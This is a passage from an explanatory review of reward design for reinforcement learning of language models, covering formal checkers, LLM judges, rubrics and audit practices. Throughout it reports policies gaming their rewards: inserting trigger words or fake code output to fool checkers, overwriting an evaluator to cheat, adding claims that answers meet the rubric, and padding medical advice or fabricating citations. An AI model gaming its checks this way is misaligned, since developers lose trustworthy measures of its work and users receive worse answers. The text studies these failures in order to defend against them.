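Developers still commonly use formal checks for verifiable tasks and learned rewards for open-ended ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models are now trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RLVR, advises developers to make tasks verifiable where possible and to use a learned reward for open-ended helpfulness. Developers have also extended RLVR to medicine and writing, where an LLM judge replaces the checking program. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls these rewards "semi-verifiable".

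### Turning an error message into a reward

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show where the mistake is. Reinforcement learning via symbolic feedback (RLSF), the method that Jha and colleagues propose, uses the rest of a tool's output as well. Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy writes an answer in a formal language, such as C++ or a chemical notation.
2. A tool analyses the answer and returns a certificate, such as a list of the lines that contain errors.
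3. A reward function converts the certificate into a list of numbers, one for each token of the answer.
4. PPO updates the policy with those rewards.

The checking tool must evaluate segments of the answer separately, whether they are lines, words or characters. It doesn't have to be differentiable, so an ordinary compiler can be used.

In the programming task, the policy translates pseudocode into C++. The g++ compiler marks the lines with errors. If the program compiles, a test suite gives the share of tests it passes, r. If it doesn't, r is 0. The reward for each token is then

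1 + r, if the compiler finds no error in its line

0, if the compiler finds an error in its line

In a ten-line program with one faulty line, the tokens in the faulty line earn 0 and those in the other nine lines earn 1. If the program instead compiles, every token earns 1 + r, where r is the fraction of tests passed, so a 60% pass rate earns each token 1.6. The markers for the start and end of the text earn 1 + r only if the program compiles.

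This rule locates syntax errors but not logic errors. If a wrong sign in line seven makes half the tests fail, all ten lines receive 1.5, because the test suite doesn't identify the faulty line. Even the location of a syntax error can be slightly off, since a compiler may report a missing semicolon on the next line.

The three chemistry tasks are to write a molecule that fits a description, to predict the product of a reaction (forward synthesis) and to find reactants that would make a given product (retrosynthesis). The policy writes molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a structure as a string of characters. RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit, finds unclosed rings, invalid characters and atoms with too many bonds, and the reward penalises the character responsible where possible. The reward also checks for conservation of mass. A predicted product must not contain atoms that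 the reactants lack, and any extra atoms are penalised. Proposed reactants must include every atom in the product, and if one is missing, the whole answer loses its reward. An answer also loses its whole reward if the molecule lacks a functional group named in the description.

The last task is the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. An algebra program checks the steps the policy proposes.

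### What symbolic feedback achieved

Jha and colleagues trained three code models on solutions to 519 competition problems and tested them on 158 others. All three had first gone through supervised fine-tuning.

| Model and training | Programs that compile | Test cases passed | Programs that pass every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 2B, supervised only | 11.3% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Then yes/no reward | 54.9% | 24.7% | 12.8% |
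| Or token reward | 64.0% | 41.3% | 28.8% |
| StableCode 3B, supervised only | 12.0% | 10.8% | 10.0% |
| Then yes/no reward | 48.4% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| Or token reward | 54.3% | 18.4% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, supervised only | 2.2% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Then yes/no reward | 20.0% | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| Or token reward | 38.9% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-3.5, no fine-tuning | 29.1% | 24.3% | 21.0% |

Jha and colleagues write that their models surpass GPT-3.5, which is rumoured to be about 100 times larger. All three write more programs that compile than GPT-3.5 does, but only CodeGemma writes more that pass every test. GPT-3.5 was also not trained on this dataset, so its score is weak evidence of how a larger model would perform with the same training.

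In chemistry, the main measure is how often the answer exactly matches the reference molecule.

| Model and training | Molecule from a description | Product of a reaction | Reactants for a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, supervised only | 1.1% | 7.2% | 23.3% |
| Then yes/no reward | 4.0% | 10.4% | 28.5% |
| Or token reward | 13.6% | 21.3% | 32.1% |
| Galactica 1.3B, supervised only | 0.5% | 8.0% | 22.3% |
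| Then yes/no reward | 2.7% | 11.7% | 26.1% |
| Or token reward | 8.5% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4, no fine-tuning | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

On the Game of 24, token rewards raised Llama 2 7B's success rate from 1% to 26% and a small Gemma model's from 2% to 17%. With yes/no rewards, both models solved only 1% of games. With the same search method, GPT-3.5 solved 19% and GPT-4 solved 69%. The test had only 100 games, so Llama's seven-point lead over GPT-3.5 is not much larger than its standard error of about six points.

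### What the baselines leave open

The paper argues against unsound reward models, but none of its baselines used one. It compares token-level rewards with supervised training and with yes/no rewards from symbolic tools. A compiler's report of whether code compiles is as sound as its list of faulty lines, so the difference in results can't measure the benefit of soundness.

In the programming task, the yes/no reward depended only on whether the program compiled, while the token reward also depended on the test results. The yes/no reward made four times as many of StableCode's programs compile, but the share of test cases passed hardly changed. Among the programs that compiled, the average share of tests passed fell from about 90% to 23% with the yes/no reward and to 34% with the token reward.

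The token reward may produce more working programs mostly because it adds test results. Once a program compiles, every token gets the same reward, which therefore doesn't indicate which line caused a failed test. A fairer baseline would give the whole program a single score based on the same compiler errors and test results.

The chemistry baseline was fairer because its yes/no reward used the same specification as the token reward. Locating the errors roughly doubled Mistral's exact matches for reaction products, from 10.4% to 21.3%, which is good evidence that more detailed feedback helps.

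A reward that gives partial credit can train a model better than a stricter one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool. One version received a reward only if its answer exactly matched the reference. Two others received partial credit based on an F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference. After the same amount of training, the exact-match version did worst with each of the three random seeds, even when scored by exact match. This happened even though partial credit can reward a wrong answer that shares words with the right one. The result covers one small model and one training corpus, and the paper doesn't establish the cause.

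To measure the effect of soundness alone, a developer would train two copies of the same policy on the same prompts. A reward model would score one copy's answers and a formal checker would score the other's, each giving a single number per answer. An independent expert or a stricter checker would then grade the answers from both copies.

### Learned scorers and checkers on the same task

The reading experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues comes closest to that design. Training with a reward model fitted to human judgements made the policy's wrong answers more convincing without making it more accurate, while training with a reward based on the answer key improved accuracy. Other comparisons use language models as graders instead of reward models fitted to preferences.

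Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, trained four policies on mathematics, once with a rule-based checker and once with an LLM judge. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Policy | Before training | Rule-based checker | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% |
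| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% |

The rule-based checker did better every time. The Llama result is the most informative, because Qwen's mathematics models can improve with almost any reward. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on one of these tests, MATH-500, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The test may have been in the model's pretraining data. The model could complete the text of more than half of the problems when given the first 60% of each.

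Rule-based checkers sometimes reject correct answers written in unfamiliar forms. A rule may fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. They rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger policies, probably because those policies solve problems with more complicated answers.

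Huang and colleagues therefore had a small language model recheck every answer that the rules rejected. The resulting policy averaged 57.3% on six tests, against 55.0% with the rules alone, but training took about 26% longer. They then fine-tuned the small model to grade better. Among the answers the rules had rejected, it now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But the policy trained against it learned to fool it and reached only 55.6% at its best. When probed, graders that write out their reasoning often accepted empty characters or garbled text. Graders that return only a verdict were much harder to fool, and a training run with one of them showed no hacking.

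These experiments support using a checker where one exists, but they don't isolate the effect of soundness either, because a policy can learn less from a grader that makes more mistakes even if it never exploits those mistakes.

### A sound check of the wrong specification

When asked for the product of a reaction, GPT-4 wrote a valid molecule 93.1% of the time and the reference product 0.4% of the time. If a developer rewarded validity alone, RDKit could check it without error, and almost all of GPT-4's answers would earn the reward even though almost none matched the reference. Few of them were near misses, since their average structural similarity to the reference was only 37.5%. After training with symbolic feedback, Galactica's predicted products were valid 99.8% of the time but still matched the reference only 19.8% of the time.

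The conservation check catches some of the wrong answers that the validity check misses, but not all of them. For example, ethanol and acetic acid react to form ethyl acetate. The answer "ethanol" is wrong, but it passes both checks because it is a valid molecule and contains no atom that the reactants lack. A policy could therefore earn full reward by copying one of the reactants.

Exact matching has the opposite fault. It can reject legitimate answers. Jha and colleagues deliberately chose inputs with several possible outputs, so some answers that didn't match the single reference may still have been chemically sound.

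Test suites leave similar gaps. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study, an attacker making repeated attempts found a patch that passed the tests despite being known to be wrong for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. Lean, a widely used proof checker, guarantees that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended problem. If someone mistakenly formalises a claim about "every even prime greater than 2", any conclusion about such numbers is provable because none exist.

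A gap in the specification doesn't always damage the policy. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on new problems unchanged. In another, the task was to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker checked only the labels. Policies learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule, and one did so on up to 74% of hard tasks.

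### Right answers with invented evidence

A doctor who asks whether to prescribe a drug needs the reasons as well as the answer. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, give the example of a model that correctly recommends a heart drug but claims the drug cuts events by 38%, when the trial showed 14%. Checking the answer against a key would miss this mistake, because the recommendation is right.

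Their policy, built on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, searches clinical guidelines, a medical knowledge graph and research abstracts. It then summarizes the evidence, with a citation for each claim, and answers the question. After supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained one version with a reward only for the correct final answer, and another with a reward that also depended on the evidence. In the table, a claim counts as fabricated if it has no citation or the cited source doesn't support it.

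| Measure | Supervised only | Reward for the final answer | Reward for answer and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on medical exams | 69.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Fabricated claims | 16.5% | 31.8% | 4.7% |
| Overlap with physicians' evidence (F1) | 65.1 | 58.7 | 82.6 |
| Safety in open consultations (0–100) | 50.5 | 51.3 | 64.5 |

Rewarding only the final answer raised accuracy by 5 points and nearly doubled the rate of fabrication. The policy seems to have answered from memory and added citations afterwards. When Chen and colleagues replaced the retrieved documents with irrelevant text, the policy lost only 5 points of accuracy, while the version trained on evidence lost 17. GPT-5.5 judged which claims were fabricated and agreed well with physicians (kappa of 0.82).

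The second reward gives credit for a correct answer only if the evidence holds up. Leaving out two smaller terms, which concern the searches, it is

R = a · g + 0.5 f

where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For each claim, a separate model estimates the probability that the cited source supports it. If every claim scores above 0.7, f is the average of those probabilities and g is 1. If any claim falls short, f is −0.5 and g is 0.

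A correct answer with three claims that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75 receives a reward of 1.41. If the last claim scored 0.6 instead, the reward would be −0.25. A wrong answer with the original three claims would receive 0.41, so a wrong answer with well-supported claims scores higher than a correct answer with one unsupported claim. In a version that still rewarded good evidence but lacked the gate g, 12.8% of claims were fabricated.

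This remedy brings back a learned scorer, since it uses a model to compare claims with sources, and that model can be wrong. The policy probably didn't just learn to exploit the scorer's errors, since GPT-5.5 and a second independent judge also found less fabrication. But a claim can match its source and still leave out an important caveat, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A supported claim also doesn't prove that the evidence determined the answer.

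### When the checker's mistakes are random

Suppose 20% of a policy's answers are correct, and the checker has false-positive and false-negative rates of 10%. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker accepts 180 correct ones and 80 wrong ones, so 31% of the rewarded answers are wrong. Training can still work, because a correct answer is rewarded 90% of the time and a wrong one only 10%.

Cai and colleagues express this as a formula. If R is the reward that a perfect checker would give (1 or 0), ρ₀ the false-positive rate and ρ₁ the false-negative rate, the average reward from the real checker is

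(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) R + ρ₀

The second term is the same for every answer, so it cancels when GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. The first term shrinks the gap in average reward between correct and wrong answers, here from 1 to 0.8. As long as ρ₀ + ρ₁ is less than 1, correct answers still receive a higher reward on average. The result assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct.

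Under the exact solution to the RLHF objective, a smaller reward gap between correct and incorrect answers has little effect on final accuracy if the KL penalty is weak. With β at 0.1, the policy in this example ends up correct 99.9% of the time with the noisy checker and slightly more often with a perfect one. With β at 0.5, it is correct 55% of the time with the noisy checker and 65% with the perfect one, so under a strong penalty, the noise lowers final accuracy rather than only slowing training.

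Experiments broadly agree, though policies differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi report that one Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. A Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped. False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same small gap. In one programming experiment with a gap of 0.3, accuracy was 14.6% when most errors were false positives, 16.0% when most were false negatives, and 20.8% with a perfect checker.

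### When the policy can trigger the mistakes

Now suppose the checker accepts every answer that contains a certain phrase. Before training, 8% of answers are wrong and contain that phrase. The checker accepts no other wrong answers, and it still rejects 10% of correct answers at random. Both error rates are the same as before, and 31% of rewarded answers are still wrong.

| Kind of answer | Share before training | Average reward, random errors | Average reward, phrase always accepted |
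|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, with the phrase | 8% | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, without the phrase | 72% | 0.1 | 0 |

Wrong answers with the phrase now receive a higher reward than correct ones. The best policy is correct only 48% of the time with β at 0.1, and 25% with β at 0.05. A developer who measured only the two error rates before training could not have told the two checkers apart.

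In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained policies to add and subtract decimals, using a perfect checker to which they added one fault at a time. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. A rule that rejected correct answers in a common format had the same effect, because the policy learned to avoid that format.

False positives that the policy could trigger did more harm. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start of mostly correct solutions and its progress stalled. When the trigger was "python", the policy replaced the arithmetic with imitation code followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker.

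A tolerance for nearly correct answers also caused a plateau. By about step 50 the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer, so all answers to a prompt earned the same reward and the policy had no signal to learn from. Egashira and colleagues also found that an error pattern lopsided around the true value could cause collapse, while a symmetric pattern caused only a plateau, even though its error rate was higher. This is probably because a policy can safely land inside a symmetric tolerance by aiming for the true value, whereas a one-sided tolerance rewards it for aiming to that side. If a checker accepted dosage calculations that were slightly too high but never ones that were too low, the policy's answers would therefore probably drift upwards.

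### Correcting for a known error rate

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections for a checker whose error rates the developer can estimate. The first replaces the checker's verdict V, which is 1 or 0, with

(V − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, the corrected reward is 1.125 for an accepted answer and −0.125 for a rejected one. Correct answers then average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0, as they would with a perfect checker. But if the checker accepts any answer containing a certain phrase, a wrong answer with that phrase always receives 1.125, more than the average for a correct answer. The correction doesn't remove this advantage because it rescales the rewards without changing their order.

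The second correction needs only the false-negative rate, ρ₁. It gives each accepted answer a weight of ρ₁ and each rejected answer a weight of ρ₁ − 1. The researchers estimated ρ₁ during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a small language model. With this estimate, the correction raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker alone for the four policies in the earlier table.

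They also tried noise that depended on an answer's format, with a false-negative rate of 5% for some formats and 45% for others. Without a correction, training lowered the policy's accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. With either correction, accuracy rose to about 31%. The false-positive rate in this test was the same for every format, so the policy had no way to learn to trigger false positives. Gupta and Joshi note that neither correction has been tested against false positives that the policy could exploit.

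### Auditing the checker

Because the policy's answers change during training, a developer has to keep testing the checker after training begins.

1. Before training, collect about 16 answers per task and compare the checker's verdicts with those of a stricter check, such as a larger test suite. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, an audit of this size predicted which test suites would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst removed about half of the false positives.
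2. Submit answers that should always fail: an empty answer, a copy of the question, a single punctuation mark, a program that prints only the expected outputs.
3. Keep the tests and the scoring program where the policy can't change them. Gupta and Joshi describe a small model that could overwrite its evaluator. By the end it cheated on 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems.
4. At several points in training, have an expert or a stricter checker mark a random sample of accepted answers and another of rejected ones. If 300 accepted answers contain no mistake, the true share of mistakes is probably below 1%. Report the two kinds of error separately.
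5. If the checker rejects many correct answers, add a second check for rejected answers only, and watch that check's false positives most closely.

Occasional use of a better checker may not undo the harm. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker at every tenth training step, this only delayed the plateau in policies that would have reached one. They had to use it at every second step to prevent a collapse, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

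## Choosing a reward where no formal check exists

On some tasks, a formal check covers only part of each answer, so a developer training a policy has to score the rest with something weaker. For example, a program can confirm that the cases cited in a legal memo exist but not that they support the client's argument, and a calculator can check the arithmetic behind a drug dose but not whether the patient should take the drug.

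| Reward | What the developer can rely on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric applied by an LLM judge | Anyone can read the criteria and the verdict on each | Missing criteria, and mistakes by the judge |
| Reward model that reasons before scoring | Each score comes with a written critique | The critique can be wrong even when the score is right |
| Grader of individual steps | A low score points to a particular step | Missing steps, and facts the grader doesn't know |
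| Checks that veto an answer, with a learned score for the rest | An answer that fails a sound check can't win | Everything the checks don't cover |

### Turning a rubric into a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model read reference answers to about 20,000 medical questions and write a rubric for each question, with 7.5 criteria on average. The model labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the team gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. During training, an LLM judge decides which criteria the policy's answer meets. The reward is

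r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

where w is a criterion's weight and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. An answer earns a pitfall's points by avoiding the pitfall. In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. The second version did better overall, but it hides how much each criterion counted.

The team tested the method on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 realistic health conversations with criteria written by physicians. For the comparison below, they trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,500 of them and tested it on 1,000 others. The rubric rows use the single-score version.

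| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about 8 points, and using both added 12. Rubrics written by physicians did no better than rubrics a model wrote from reference answers, so expert knowledge may matter more than who writes the criteria.

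In the paper's main experiments, GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward and also graded the HealthBench answers, so the policy may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The best rubric method beat direct scoring by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but by only 7% on GPQA-Diamond, whose multiple-choice science questions have an answer key.

### A dangerous answer with a higher score

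One question in the dataset is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies his base deficit (a measure of how much alkali the blood lacks) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer is to start with only about 150 mEq, because rapid correction is risky.

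Suppose answer A works through the formula, warns about overcorrection in general terms, and then recommends all 780 mEq. Answer B shows no calculation but recommends about 150 mEq, explaining that correcting the whole deficit at once is dangerous.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A (780 mEq) | Answer B (150 mEq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
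| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then the lower dose | 0.7 | First half only | No |
| Uses the patient's values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 55%, or 68% with a lenient judge | 49% |

The dangerous answer scores higher even if the judge makes no mistakes, because its points for the calculation make up for the wrong dose. A lenient judge who accepts half of the fourth criterion widens the gap.

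### How well judges apply the criteria

HealthBench's criteria carry positive or negative points. An answer might earn 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested the benchmark's grader, GPT-4.1, on 3,000 examples that physicians had also graded. Agreement between the grader and the physicians was 0.707, slightly higher than the 0.681 among the physicians.

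These figures are macro-F1 scores, which average one F1 score for "met" and another for "not met" so that a judge can't do well just by giving the more common verdict (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). If both verdicts were equally common and mistakes went equally in both directions, 0.707 would mean that the grader and a physician disagreed on 29% of criteria, or three or four of the twelve in a typical rubric. Many such disagreements cancel out in an average over thousands of answers, but they may not in training, because the policy can learn which mistakes raise its reward.

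Cheaper judge models make more mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several with a panel of three frontier models. On medical answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria and GPT-4o-mini on 82.9%. A smaller Qwen model agreed on 61.9%, and nearly all of its mistakes were criteria it wrongly marked as met.

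### When the policy learns the judge's mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues then trained some policies against a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others against a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted and calculated what share the whole panel rejected. With the weaker judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

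The judge's most common mistake, a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. It also accepted answers that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim, and gave credit for claims it had inferred. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

Judges can also give an answer a higher score because it includes claims about its own quality. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes policies that learned to include claims that their answers were correct or met the rubric. Their scores fell when a judge regraded the answers with instructions to ignore such claims. For one trained policy, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric scores no longer separated good answers from bad ones on those prompts.

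A stronger judge doesn't make up for criteria that the rubric omits. Even after training with the stronger judge, panel models given the medical rubrics preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while the same models without the rubrics preferred the original policy on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

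The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 9% depended on whether claims were true or unwanted content was absent. It is easier to list what an answer should mention than every way it could be wrong. The trained policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones.

### Higher coverage, worse advice

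*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result on criteria the policy had never trained on. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics and measured two HealthBench scores. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, the kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

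| Policy | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The policy trained on the weighted sum wrote more than 10,000 characters in response to a prompt that said only that a baby had a fever, and the answer failed both of the physicians' criteria. The policy's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, also fell from 65.2% to 62.6%. Shortening the answers by 42% didn't change their appropriateness, so length alone didn't explain the drop in appropriateness. A stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the policy from learning.

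The researchers could see the wrong incentive before training. They edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward. Any developer can run this experiment on a new rubric with few resources.

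Their remedy, ProRubric, puts related criteria into two to five groups and gives a group's points only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels its points. Grouping recovered part of the lost appropriateness, but the policy remained well below its starting point. One reason may be that points from different groups are still added together. If one group in the bicarbonate example covered the calculation (the formula, the steps, the patient's values and the base deficit) and another covered the dose and its risks, a lenient judge would give the dangerous answer 51% and the safe one 49%.

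Language models applied the criteria and made the comparisons in both experiments, and no physician read the trained policies' answers. The judges don't always agree. For science answers in the second experiment, one preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and another in 90%. In medicine both preferred it, in 66% and 94% of pairs. The evidence that rubric scores can diverge from other measures of quality is therefore strong for medical advice, but how much worse off a patient would be is unknown. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) reports that total rubric scores rose while some component scores fell in chat and science as well as medicine.

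### Revising the rubric during training

A developer can look for loopholes before the policy finds them. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, train on tasks and rubrics that a language model writes, and test each rubric before use:

1. One copy of a model sees the rubric and writes an answer that scores well while being as useless as possible.
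2. Another copy answers the question honestly without seeing the rubric.
3. If the honest answer doesn't win by at least 0.20, the system proposes new criteria. It keeps only those that favour the honest answer.
4. The system attacks the revised rubric again, for at most two rounds, and adds the task to the training set even if the attack still works.

The loopholes found also change the instructions for writing later rubrics.

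In one task, an 82-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat needed advice about blood thinners. An answer could earn a high score even if it underestimated her stroke risk and recommended a reduced dose of the drug apixaban. The standard rule allows the reduction only if the patient meets at least two of three conditions, on age, weight and kidney function, and the question gave only her age. After the system added criteria for both errors, the average reward for the policy's answers fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

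On HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks written by physicians, a nine-billion-parameter policy scored 0.424 after training on unrevised tasks and rubrics. Revising the writing instructions during training raised the score to 0.506, and adding the attacks raised it to 0.533. A 27-billion-parameter policy trained on medical tasks also gained 5.6 points over its starting model on a test of legal work. These scores still come from an LLM judge applying rubrics, though experts wrote the rubrics and a second judge gave the same ranking.

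The repairs cut the useless answer's average lead from 0.43 to 0.01, but after the first repair during training, the attacker found a new loophole in 247 of 293 cases. The method also can't repair an error that both answers share, because a new criterion has to distinguish one answer from the other. For example, if the model has learned a wrong dose as correct, neither copy of it will reveal the error.

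Dai and colleagues sorted 12,147 cases in which the answer that scored highest on the rubric lost a comparison made without it. About a third of these answers contained a wrong or unsafe claim that no criterion penalised. Another 29% of cases resulted from loosely worded criteria, such as one that asks an answer to mention something "in some way". In 14%, the answer key was wrong, outdated or too narrow. Missing penalties were the most common problem in law and finance, at 39%.

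Other methods make it harder for a policy to learn one fixed rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each training step. Its monitoring procedure would be useful with any rubric. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers, and the developer tracks the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts. This procedure would miss mistakes that both judges make.

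### Graders that reason or read each step

A generative reward model writes a critique before it gives a verdict. This may help it notice a mistake that a single score would miss, but training usually rewards only the verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) writes the probability of a critique c and verdict l, given a prompt and two answers, as

P(c, l) = P(c) · P(l given c)

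and points out that the training labels supervise only the second factor. A reward model that prefers the right legal answer because of a repealed statute therefore gets the same credit as one that cites the law in force. The critique shows a lawyer what to check, but it doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound.

Tools can supply some of the missing knowledge. *AgentV-RL* (2026) trains a grader that calls tools as it reasons. Choosing among 128 solutions per problem on the MATH-500 test, it picked a correct answer 79.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reasoning model of the same size. On 30 harder competition problems, it got 16 right, compared with 11 for the reasoning model. These results come from choosing among answers, so they don't show whether the grader would stay accurate if a policy were trained to raise its scores.

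*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that grading individual steps gives more detailed feedback than grading a whole answer but requires more annotation and computation. Final answers alone can reveal little about the quality of the reasoning. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), where a program could score the reasoning exactly, a checker given only outcomes picked the better of two texts no more often than chance. But learned step graders also accept some flawed reasoning, and the one trained for MedPRMBench missed almost half of the omitted prerequisites.

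### Checks that overrule the learned score

Many developers add the results of formal checks to a learned score. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training models to write research reports, weights the rubric score at 0.5, format and citations at 0.2 each, and use of search at 0.1. A report with useless citations can still earn 80% of the reward.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how software environments respond, gives its rubric nine times the weight of its formal check. The rubric averages five ratings from 1 to 5, and both parts use a scale that goes up to 25. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, failing the check lowers the reward by 2.5 points, and raising the average rating by 0.56 offsets this. The check is a useful signal against reward hacking, as its developers intend, but a response that fails it can still receive a high reward.

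With a veto, a high learned score can't compensate for a failed check. The simplest version gives zero to any answer that fails. But if every answer to a prompt fails, GRPO gets no training signal from that prompt. A developer can avoid this by using two separate ranges, for example 0 to 0.4 for answers that fail and 0.6 to 1 for those that pass, and ranking answers within each range by their learned score.

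*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) uses this kind of design. Measured against the formal checker, its reward model had a median AUROC of 0.92, so in a typical group of answers it scored a correct one above a wrong one about 92% of the time. The mean was only 0.79 because the reward model did much worse in some groups. The separate score ranges prevent these mistakes from placing an answer the checker rejected above one it accepted. The reward model can still mislead training within a range, for example by scoring the more verbose of two correct answers higher.

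A veto guarantees only what its checks cover, so a citation check can't replace an accuracy check. Agnoli and colleagues graded Google's AI-written search summaries for health questions and found no relation between how well the summaries matched their cited pages and how accurate they were by physicians' criteria.

The program also has to handle answers it can't process. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a system for training agents, sends an answer to an LLM judge if its rule-based check fails to run. This prevents gaps in the reward, but if the judge is more lenient than the rule, a policy could earn more reward by writing answers that break the check.

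### What current recipes use

Technical reports from 2026 show that learned scores remain common for open-ended tasks, usually alongside formal checks. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large open-weight Chinese model, describes a general training stage that covers correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on particular tasks. This stage combines rules, outcome reward models, which give a single score to a whole answer, and generative reward models. According to the report, generative reward models are harder to exploit but give less consistent scores.

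*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on another open-weight model, treats tasks without verifiable answers separately. For these, a generative reward model compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and penalises excessive length. The developers trained the reward model on pairs of answers with a loss like that of a conventional reward model, so human or machine preferences still determine the reward, even though the model can write out its reasoning.

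| System | Where rules decide | Where a learned or prompted model scores |
|---|---|---|
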